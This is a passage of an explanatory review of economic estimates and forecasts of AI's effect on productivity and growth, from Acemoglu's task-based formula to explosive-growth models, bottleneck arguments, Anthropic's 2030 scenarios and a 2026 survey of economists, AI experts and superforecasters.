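It is harder to know how to adjust the labour saving. The experiments are as old as the ratings, and the one on professional writing used ChatGPT-3.5. But not all newer evidence shows larger savings. METR's experiment with programmers found only a small speed-up, far below what Anthropic's staff reported. *AI Economics* (2026), a personal blog, compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on records of how people use Claude. The second is between 0.7 and 1.8 points a year, and the two differ mostly in the gain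 per task, not in exposure. People presumably use Claude for tasks it does well, so the savings on those tasks may be larger than on exposed tasks in general.

In the interview *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu similarly complains that most of the experimental research looks at easy, well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy. He put the TFP gain over the next decade at about 0.55%, slightly less than his formula gives. He also said that huge gains from automation would require something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. His low figure therefore depends partly on his forecast of AI capability, and someone who expects AGI by 2030 has no reason to accept it.

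### What the formula leaves out

The blog post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* accuses Acemoglu of claiming to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects and then setting aside the most important ones. This is not quite fair to Acemoglu's paper, which states that its result holds as long as AI works by making tasks cheaper or workers more productive at them, but the objection does apply to anyone who quotes 0.07 points as the whole effect of AI.

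The formula leaves out new tasks, among other things. It weights each task by what the economy already spends on it, so a task that nobody did before has a weight of zero, however valuable it becomes. A list of tasks from 1985 would have given no weight to running a website. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that new tasks are the real way for AI to complement workers, so even he thinks the formula is missing something important. Korinek and colleagues include new tasks, but in their model these only preserve work for people and don't add value to output. Arnon's projection also leaves out new products and changes in quality, and AI could make quality worse as well as better.

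The formula also doesn't account for AI that improves after the estimate, unless the economist builds the improvement into the inputs. Aghion and Bunel do this by assuming cheaper computing, and Arnon does it by letting the savings grow. Any such adjustment is a forecast of AI's capability or deployment, with all the weaknesses of those forecasts.

The formula also doesn't cover growth after the period it is applied to. It gives a one-off rise in the level of TFP, which economists divide by ten to get a yearly figure. Once AI has spread as far as it will, growth returns to its old rate. If AI sped up research, more discoveries could raise growth for much longer, so Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound. They also say it may be too high, because a few large firms control much of the data and computing power and could keep competitors out. Korinek and colleagues include research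 and find that it adds very little by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger, because ideas take decades to accumulate and research still depends on physical work. Their model deliberately leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

Hulten's theorem is less accurate for large price changes because it uses the spending shares from before the change, and spending shifts when a task becomes much cheaper. If people cannot easily use the cheap task in place of others, its share of spending falls and further cuts in its cost matter less, whereas if they can, its share grows and further cuts matter more. The error may be modest in practice. For the extreme scenario, the MIT Stone Center reports a TFP gain of 14.4% from the simple multiplication and 13.4% from the full model. That comparison depends on the model's assumption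 that tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

The formula also puts a ceiling on the gain. Suppose AI could do every task and made all labour free. The first three inputs would be 100%, and with labour's share at 57% the formula would give a TFP gain of 57% over ten years, or less than 5% a year. The investment that follows a rise in productivity would add to this, but not nearly enough to reach explosive growth of 30% a year. Since no choice of inputs could produce explosive growth, a low estimate from this formula is not evidence against it.

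### The productivity statistics so far

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper completed mostly in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on American productivity growth appears small so far. Adoption is growing fast, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute this mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and code.

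Company executives report much the same. In a survey that the economist Nick Bloom presented at Princeton in 2026, 91% said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity over the past three years. On average, they thought it had raised sales by 0.24% over that period. They expected a gain of 2.25% over the next three years, although 39% still expected no effect on productivity.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, by contrast, calculates that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average of 1.4% over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). Official statisticians had cut their estimate of the jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace, so each worker must have produced more. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that the data are noisy and that spending on AI infrastructure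 may account for the growth.

The size of the jump is another reason for doubt. If AI caused all of it, AI was already adding 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in 2025. The OECD projects the same gain in its fastest scenario for the United States, in which about 60% of firms use AI in their core business by 2034. AI seems unlikely to have had that effect while most firms barely used it. The Federal Reserve economists' reading is more plausible, though AI may have contributed a little.

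A small effect today is weak evidence about which long-run estimate is right. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, so most of the gain comes late. Suppose firms have so far realised 5% of the gain that AI will bring over the decade. TFP would then be 0.03% higher than without AI if Acemoglu is right, and 0.34% higher if Aghion and Bunel are. Spread over four years, the difference is less than 0.1 points a year. Nobody could detect a difference that small, because American productivity growth often changes by a whole point from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. In Arnon's model, AI's contribution in 2025 is just 0.01 points.

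Much larger forecasts are just as hard to rule out. Korinek and colleagues note that the muted effects on jobs so far fit both their modest scenario and the early part of their extreme one, because the two diverge almost entirely after 2027. By 2030 they should be easy to tell apart, with TFP 0.7% higher in the modest scenario and 13.4% higher in the extreme one. Acemoglu's estimate will take longer to distinguish from Aghion and Bunel's, because even when AI is spreading at full speed, the two differ by well under the usual yearly swings.

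The data are evidence against the expectation that AI would be adding a percentage point or more to productivity growth by now, but not against large effects later. Carollo and colleagues think that "large and persistent productivity effects" are likely. They base this on how widely AI is spreading, how fast it is improving and how many related inventions it has prompted, not on the productivity statistics.

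## Models in which AI speeds up growth itself

Adding up cost savings task by task gives a one-off gain, after which growth returns to its old rate. Forecasts of explosive growth come from models with a feedback loop. An economy can build more machines as it gets richer, but its workforce still grows slowly. If AI could do workers' jobs, people could spend part of the economy's output on more AI systems and machines, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Some of the AI systems would also do research that made the others more productive. Growth would keep accelerating until the economy ran short of something it could not make more of.

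*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models in which AI speeds up growth. In the simplest one, machines can do everything a worker does, so growth depends on how many new machines one machine can build in a year. Output grows fast but at a steady rate if that number stays constant, and growth accelerates if research raises it. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. Automating only research might not, because research may have its own limits. They don't estimate how likely either kind of automation is.

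### The condition for acceleration

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, express the feedback in two equations. The first describes output:

Y = A × K^β

Here A is the level of technology and K is capital, which includes AI systems. If capital grows by 1%, output grows by β%. Today β is roughly 0.4, because extra machines are of limited use without extra workers. If AI could replace the workers, β would be close to 1, and doubling capital would roughly double output.

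The second equation describes how research produces ideas:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ ÷ A^φ

R is the amount of research, λ is how strongly progress responds to more of it, and φ is how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 for λ/φ from a study of American research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, permanently doubling research eventually raises A by about 25%, since 2^0.32 ≈ 1.25.

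Growth accelerates if β + λ/φ is greater than 1. Suppose λ/φ is 0.32 and an economy doubles both its capital and its research. If β is 1, the extra capital doubles output and the extra ideas raise it by another 25%, so output ends up 2.5 times as large. Because output has more than doubled, the next expansion can be bigger. If β is 0.4, output grows only 1.65-fold and the next expansion has to be smaller. In this example, growth accelerates only if β is above 0.68.

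The table shows an example with λ = 1 and φ = 3.1. The economy spends fixed shares of its output on research and new capital, nothing wears out, and the population is constant. In the first two columns, technology starts out growing at 1% a year and capital at 3%. In the last column, both start out growing two and a half times as fast.

| Years from start | Growth if workers are still needed (β = 0.4) | Growth if AI replaces workers (β = 1) | The same with a faster start |
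|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 4.0% | 10% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 4.4% | 13% |
| 25 | 1.8% | 5.3% | 26% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 7.8% | infinite after about 41 years |
| 75 | 1.3% | 15% | – |

Output can't become infinite, because something would run out first. But an economy can meet the condition for acceleration and still take a very long time to accelerate. Growth that starts at 4% takes almost ninety years to reach 30%. So anyone who forecasts explosive growth in the 2030s has to explain why growth would start out fast, as well as why it would accelerate.

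### Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could speed up growth because AI workers could be cheap. They estimated that in 2023 it cost about $15,000 to run as much computation as a human brain does. If software used that computation as well as a brain does, an economy that invested 20% of its output in AI workers and other capital would grow by more than 30% a year, even without any new ideas.

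This result depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computation. Some estimates are ten times higher, which would raise the cost to $150,000. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the economy would then have to invest all its output to grow that fast. They point out that the price of computation has been halving about every two and a half years, so an error of that size would delay explosive growth by about eight years rather than rule it out. But their calculation leaves out the cost of the robots an AI worker would need to lay bricks or care for a patient.

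They also consider nine objections and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. On regulation, they note that Britain once banned the export of its new industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and that smugglers defeated both bans. On natural resources, they estimate that humanity could use about a thousand times as much energy as it does now and build on nearly a hundred times as much land. If those resources allowed the economy to reach a hundred times its current size, it could grow at 30% a year for about 17 years.

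Trammell and Korinek also think that natural resources would limit growth but still allow it to accelerate greatly. Owners of natural resources receive less than 5% of income today. If their share stayed at 5% and machines did all the work, technical progress of 1% a year would produce growth of about 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when capital earns a third of income and workers most of the rest. But if some resource were essential to production, its share of income would rise as it became scarce, and growth would eventually stop.

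Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century, and they consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 study they build on, had put the chance at 30%. Both forecasts are conditional. For example, combining Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds with a 60% chance of AGI arriving this century gives about a 30% chance of explosive growth, assuming nothing else would cause it. Erdil and Besiroglu are not entirely consistent about this, since their introduction gives the same even odds to automation and explosive growth both happening.

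The 50% is also a judgement, not a model's output. Economists built these growth models to explain economies that grew by a few per cent a year at most, and Erdil and Besiroglu give this as a reason not to be confident in either direction.

### What happens when half of all tasks become free

The main objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that some tasks will remain bottlenecks, which Jones and other economists call weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that does a calculation very quickly while a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing.

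Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, and each is a poor substitute for the other. If a and b are the amounts of each that get done, one common formula for output is:

output = 1 ÷ (½ × 1/a + ½ × 1/b)

At first a and b are both 1, so output is 1. If AI takes over the first task and does ten times as much of it, output rises to 1.82. If it does a hundred times as much, output rises to 1.98. Even an unlimited amount only raises output to 2, because the second task still limits output.

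The people who used to do the first task can now move to the second, which doubles b and raises output to 4. After that, better AI for the first task adds nothing, and growth depends on how quickly people get better at the second.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This number, written σ, measures how easily people can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. At 0 they cannot do so at all, and at 1 or above bottlenecks no longer limit output. If AI makes all tasks free except for a share f, and people move to the remaining ones, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

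| Share of tasks AI cannot do | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7-fold | 4-fold | 10-fold |
| 25% | 7-fold | 16-fold | 100-fold |
| 10% | 27-fold | 100-fold | 2,200-fold |

These are one-off gains, so the growth rate depends on how long they take. A fourfold gain means growth of 32% a year if it takes five years, but only 3.5% if it takes forty. Bottlenecks limit how much richer AI can make the world, but they rule out explosive growth only if the bottleneck tasks are important enough or automation is slow enough.

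Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a σ of 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Nobody has measured substitution between all the tasks in an economy, so they rely on studies of how easily machines can replace labour, most of which give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the figure for tasks must be lower, since those studies also count firms that switch a task from workers to machines. Erdil and Besiroglu use a review of similar studies that gives a range of 0.45 to 0.87. At 0.87, the formula gives a gain of almost 50 million times from 90% automation, which is absurd. They concede that treating AI's output as unlimited exaggerates the gain when σ is close to 1.

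The history of computers supports a low value. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that people spent a smaller part of their income on it even as they used far more, as economists would expect if other tasks limited its usefulness.

Bottlenecks also delay most of the gain until most tasks are automated. If σ is 0.5 and AI takes over another 10% of today's tasks every decade, the first decade adds about 2 percentage points a year to growth. The ninth decade, when the share left to people falls from 20% to 10%, quadruples output and adds about 15 percentage points a year. Slow early growth in this model is therefore compatible with explosive growth later.

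Jones and Tonetti model the American economy with automation speeding up research and research speeding up automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. They call even this explosion slow, because it can't happen until machines take over the last tasks that hold back production. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They describe this method as "heroic" and warn that their numbers may change.

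### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In the September 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues, growth in 2030 reaches 15% in the highest scenario. Their employer, Anthropic, sells AI and could gain if investors and governments expected AI to have large effects. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), Anthropic does not say which is more likely.

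| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
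| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth a year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, that AI affects 14% of tasks and people use it for a tenth of the work on them, or 1.4% of all work. That share roughly triples by 2030 in the modest scenario. In the extreme one it grows more than twentyfold, to 30%, which would mean doubling about every nine and a half months for three and a half years. Some measures of AI's ability have grown faster than that, but firms have rarely adopted a technology so quickly.

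Research adds very little by 2030, so the 15% growth in the extreme scenario comes from automating a large amount of office work within a few years and from a building boom that leaves the capital stock 56% larger than it would otherwise be. The extra capital contributes more to GDP than the rise in TFP does, while unemployment offsets some of the gain.

Anthropic's public web page on the scenarios, *What will our economic future look like?*, describes the extreme one as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems". The modellers assume a larger productivity gain from AI each year instead of calculating the self-improvement.

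Their model also has a bottleneck because it includes no advances in robotics. AI can affect only office and professional work, which accounts for 62% of employment and about 37% of the economy's costs. With their σ of 0.5, making all that work free would raise TFP to about two and a half times its present level, so growth of 15% could not last for decades in this model. The modellers say they stop at 2030 largely because the model lacks robots.

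The results also depend on how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the rental price of capital. If it grows by only 1%, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher instead of 32%, and the average wage falls 9% below what it would have been without AI. If capital is available without limit at today's price, GDP is 43% higher and the average wage rises by 30%. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how strongly capital responds to its rental price, and that their scenarios don't vary it.

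In the Axios article *How AI might reshape the economy*, Brown (2026) adds that the scenarios exclude recessions, financial turmoil and political opposition to data centres. Most of these omitted factors would lower growth, whereas robots and faster research would raise it, so it is hard to say whether the model overestimates or underestimates growth overall.

### Moll and Imas's case against double-digit growth

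In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, published the same day as Brown's article, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They agree that AI's abilities are growing explosively and that standard growth theory allows output to do the same. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline but stress that this is not a forecast.

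They first ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, then convert the answer into a growth rate. If incomes double in that time, growth is 4.7% a year. If they rise tenfold, growth is 16.6% a year, which would make people a hundred times as rich in 30 years. This method is a good check against careless numbers, but it provides weak evidence about future growth, because a tenfold gain would seem hard to imagine whether or not it was about to happen.

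Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, and do not shift their spending to things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much of the value.
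- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

The second condition is the bottleneck argument applied to consumer spending. If AI makes legal advice almost free and people spend the savings on childcare, further progress in legal advice adds little to GDP.

But double-digit growth does not seem to require all five of Moll and Imas's conditions. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth passes 15% with almost no contribution from research and with AI doing less than a third of all work. Trammell and Korinek also conclude that automating production is enough to speed up growth greatly. The conditions are more convincing as requirements for sustaining double-digit growth for a decade or more, since a burst of growth from automating office work would run out.

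Moll and Imas have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would narrowly lose if growth matched the extreme scenario. But they would still win if growth reached 12%, which they also consider extremely unlikely, so winning would only partly confirm their argument.

Several writers had disputed the economists' reasoning before Moll and Imas published. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to Jones and Tonetti, whose fastest scenario has growth of 13% by 2040. The blog's author expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he or she thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. They disagree more about AI's capability and deployment than about economics, and no growth model can settle that. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the dispute largely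 to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth.

Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked when they wrote their review, has built GATE, a model that combines AI development with the wider economy. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth surges occur in GATE more easily than they had expected. This is some evidence that explosive growth does not depend on a single set of equations, though GATE shares many assumptions with the models Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed.

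In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Besiroglu also points out that growth accelerated greatly after the invention of farming and again after the industrial revolution, and that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up. The catch-up cases show that a society can build factories and train workers at that speed, but they are weaker evidence about the richest countries, which cannot copy technology from more advanced ones.

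The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris as saying that nobody can take today's economy and "pump it up with a bike pump" until it is thirty times larger. Morris was talking about a century of growth at the historical rate of 3.5% a year. At 30% a year, the same expansion would take 13 years, and the world would have to find new materials, energy sources and building methods in that time.

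Moll and Imas have the stronger case that growth won't stay in double digits over the next 10 to 15 years. A shorter burst is harder to rule out, especially if AI companies build useful robots. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises a journal article by Jones, also limits its claim to a decade or two. These views are compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds, which cover the whole period to 2100.

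### Which numbers decide the result

| What the models need to know | Values used | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How easily tasks substitute for each other (σ) | 0.3 to 0.87 | Indirect, from studies of capital and labour or of broad groups of occupations |
| How much research raises technology (λ/φ) | about 0.32 | Estimated from past research by people |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% in 2026; 4% to 30% in 2030 | The 2026 figure combines records of Claude use with business surveys and some guesswork; the 2030 figures are assumptions |
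| Cost of an AI worker | $15,000 in 2023 | Calculated from estimates of the brain's computation that differ tenfold |
| Share of tasks that AI cannot take over (f) | 5% to 25% | None |

Economists have estimated the first two using data from economies in which people did nearly all the thinking. Research by millions of AI systems might respond differently to extra effort. These systems could interfere with each other's work, or they could make discoveries that human researchers would miss. Some studies of occupations estimate that σ is above 1, in which case the bottlenecks would largely disappear.

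Korinek and colleagues argue that researchers could measure most of what their scenarios depend on, and that the right scenario may become clear within a year or two. That is reasonable for forecasts to 2030, since surveys can track how much work people do with AI. But these measurements will not settle what happens by 2100, which depends mostly on f, the share of tasks AI eventually does. Erdil and Besiroglu say they have no good information about f. With σ at 0.5, an economy becomes 16 times richer if AI eventually does 75% of tasks, and 100 times richer if it does 90%. These two economies could look exactly the same until AI has taken over three-quarters of all tasks.

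## What economists, AI experts and superforecasters expect

Growth models depend on numbers that nobody has measured, so people have to judge which values are likely. In a March 2026 study, Karger and colleagues paid 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public to make these judgments. Most expect AI to become much more capable by 2030, and most also expect the American economy to keep growing at close to its usual rate.

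### Who took part and what they forecast

Karger and colleagues looked for economists among people who had published papers on AI or economic growth, speakers at conferences on AI and the economy, and staff at leading economics institutions. They also invited well-known economists, including every Nobel laureate in the field, but only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from that list. Of the AI experts, 27 worked for companies that develop or apply leading AI models and 25 for American think tanks. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a government-funded tournament on world politics.

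Experts earned $100 an hour, and the survey took about eight hours. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

Respondents first read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced programmer a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
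- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenario descriptions cover only what AI can do, and an ability counts only if AI performs it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Respondents estimated the probability that each scenario would best match reality. They then forecast growth and other outcomes for 2030 and 2050, both unconditionally and assuming each scenario. For the main outcomes, they also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

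### Growth forecasts

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly growth in the late 2040s, with the median low and high figures in brackets.

| Group | Average chance of rapid progress | Growth, unconditional | Growth if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
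| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% (1.2 to 5.3) | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| General public | 18% | 3.0% (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1) |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is optimistic compared with two others that Karger and colleagues found for the same years, which were 1.3% and 1.6%. But even the growth the economists expect if AI progresses rapidly has precedents, since American growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973.

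In their written explanations, economists most often argued that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers did. Many expected ageing, trade wars, climate change or lower immigration to offset part of the gain. Others pointed to the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Karger and colleagues report that several doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

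The AI experts' median doesn't show how widely they disagree. If progress is rapid, a quarter of them expect growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s, and another quarter expect 3.1% or less. The middle half of the economists gave figures between 3.0% and 4.5%.

One superforecaster, the blogger Bayesian Investor, disagreed with nearly everyone. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), the blogger reports forecasting growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050 in a closely related survey, with an 80% range of 11% to 85%. At 32% a year, the economy would be about 260 times larger after twenty years. The blogger argues that a growing population makes an economy grow, and that human-level AI would have the same effect as very fast population growth. The typical economist's range ends at 5%, well below the bottom of the blogger's, so actual growth will fall outside at least one of the two ranges.

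### Work, wealth and electricity

At the start of 2025, 62.6% of American adults were working or looking for work. The median economist expects this share, the labour force participation rate, to fall to 58.3% by 2050, with a range of 50% to 65%. If AI progresses rapidly, the forecast is 55% (45.5% to 61%). The AI experts and superforecasters expect almost the same.

Much of the expected fall in labour force participation comes from an ageing population, not AI. Economists expect a rate of 59.2% even in the slow scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios, about 10 million workers, to AI. But economists expect unemployment of only 6% in 2050 even after rapid AI progress. People who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the two forecasts together imply that most of those who lose work to AI would leave the workforce.

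Economists also expect wealth to become more concentrated. The richest tenth of households owned 71.2% of American wealth in 2023. Their median forecast for that share in 2050 is 75% (69% to 80%). If AI progress is rapid, they expect 80% (70% to 85%), a level last seen in 1939. Superforecasters expect 75% in the rapid case.

Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 with rapid AI progress than in the unconditional forecast, but the median household's income would be only 7% higher, at $100,000 instead of about $93,000. Richer households would receive most of the extra income, if the separate median forecasts can be combined this way.

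Economists expect AI to use 8% of American electricity in 2050, up from about 1% in 2024. If progress is rapid, they expect 15%, while AI experts and superforecasters expect 19.5%.

### What it would take to change the growth forecast

Economists' median growth forecasts for the late 2040s are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.8% in the moderate one and 3.5% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives an overall forecast:

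0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 ≈ 2.6%

The next table changes one or both of the inputs for rapid progress. Where its probability rises, the other two scenarios shrink in proportion.

| Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 14% | 15% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 15% | 8.7% |

Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% adds about 0.4 percentage points to expected growth. Raising growth in the rapid case from 3.5% to 15% adds 1.6 points. Making both changes adds about 6 points, far more than the two separate effects combined, because the 15% growth rate then has a 50% chance of occurring instead of 14%.

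These economists would therefore not change their growth forecasts much even if they became certain of rapid AI progress. They would expect growth of only 3.5%. News of impressive AI systems should change their forecasts substantially only if it also changes their view of how such systems affect the economy.

The calculation is approximate because it treats medians as averages. A few very high forecasts, such as one economist's best case of 20% growth, can raise an average without changing the median. The error seems small for economists, since the calculation gives 2.6% and their unconditional median is 2.5%. For AI experts it gives 3.7%, well above their median of 3.0%, so it is less trustworthy for this group, whose views vary widely.

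### Do experts disagree about AI or about its effects?

Karger and colleagues also measured how much each kind of disagreement matters. They fitted a probability distribution to each respondent's low, middle and high forecasts, then pooled the distributions. The spread of the pooled forecasts, measured by their variance, reflects both differences between economists and each economist's own uncertainty. For growth in the late 2040s, it divides as follows:

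| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Their disagreements with each other are almost entirely about growth within a given scenario. The result for 2030 is very similar, where disagreement about growth accounts for 16.1% of the variance and disagreement about AI progress accounts for 0.3%.

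The method could have produced the opposite result. Karger and colleagues give an invented example in which one forecaster puts the chance of rapid progress at 40% and another at 10%. The first expects growth of 8% if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, and the second expects 6% and 2.4%. Disagreement about AI progress then accounts for 11% of the variance, while disagreement about growth within each scenario accounts for only 3%.

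The economists disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement adds little variance to their growth forecasts because they expect rapid progress to make little difference to growth. The study's figures imply a gap of about 1.4 percentage points between growth under rapid progress and growth in the other scenarios. The variance due to disagreement about progress is the variance of the economists' probabilities multiplied by the square of this gap. If the gap were 12.5 points and the probabilities stayed the same, this variance would be about 75 times larger, roughly as large as the variance now due to economists' disagreement about effects.

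So the 0.3% figure is small partly because economists expect AI to have modest effects. The chance of rapid progress would matter a great deal among people who expected such progress to bring explosive growth.

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) compared published forecasts and concluded the opposite: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Acemoglu's low estimate, for example, assumes that AI affects less than 5% of tasks within ten years. Cunningham also lists a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines take over all work within twenty years, growth reaches about 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%. The two studies assume such different AI that their results could differ greatly even if their authors agreed about economics.

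Karger and colleagues provide better evidence about economists as a group. They asked economists to forecast growth assuming AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and the median forecast was still only 3.5%. If the disagreement were only about how capable AI will become, that forecast should have been much closer to 18%.

But Cunningham could still be partly right, because AI automates all tasks in Korinek and Suh's model and only most of them in the rapid scenario. If bottlenecks matter, the last few tasks could account for the difference between 3.5% and 18%. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may then be about whether AI will ever do those tasks.

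### Problems with the survey

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey and 121, about 2.5% of those contacted, met the criteria for inclusion. Participation was lowest at AI companies, where a list of about 2,200 names, including some duplicates, produced only 30 completed surveys. Bayesian Investor suggests that the employees who expected the largest effects may have been too busy to take part. That is plausible, but nobody knows what effects the employees who didn't take part expected.

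The researchers gave more weight to economists from underrepresented groups, such as North Americans and those with long careers. This barely changed the results, but it can't correct for differences in opinion between respondents and non-respondents with similar careers. A better reason for confidence is that economists in a separate survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, gave a similar median forecast of 4.0% growth in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress.

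The wording of the scenarios is a more serious problem for the variance decomposition. Each scenario combines several abilities, so respondents could imagine different AI systems under the same label. In their written explanations, respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues think these departures were consistent enough that they probably didn't affect the result much.

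The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so it includes both AI that is slightly better than people at most tasks and AI that is vastly better at everything. If one economist imagines the first and another the second, the decomposition counts the resulting gap between their forecasts as disagreement about economics.

This matters more for 2050 than for 2030, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and AI will have twenty more years to improve. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress by 2030 is moderate or rapid. Someone with this view would give similar growth forecasts for 2050 in both scenarios. The decomposition would then attribute their disagreement with other respondents to AI's economic effects, when much of it is about what AI will be able to do in the 2030s.

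The 2050 question also covers growth only in the late 2040s. One economist explained that growth should be fastest while firms are adopting AI and should slow once adoption is complete. If that happened between 2035 and 2045, growth could be back to normal by 2050, though the country would be much richer. Karger and colleagues calculated that rapid progress would make the economy 25% larger, but that figure would leave out such a boom because they assumed that growth changes steadily between the survey's two periods.

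The researchers capped growth forecasts at 10% to keep a few extreme ones from dominating the pooled results, so a forecast of 32% counted as 10%. The cap does not change the medians, including the economists' 3.5%. But it hides how far apart the most optimistic respondents are, and it reduces both the measured disagreement about effects and the gap between scenarios. Without the cap, both kinds of disagreement would probably account for more variance, though it is hard to say which would increase more.

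Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. Forecasts should usually start from the historical record, so staying close to it is a mistake only if AI makes the past a poor guide, and the forecasters disagree about whether it will.

### Bets on explosive growth

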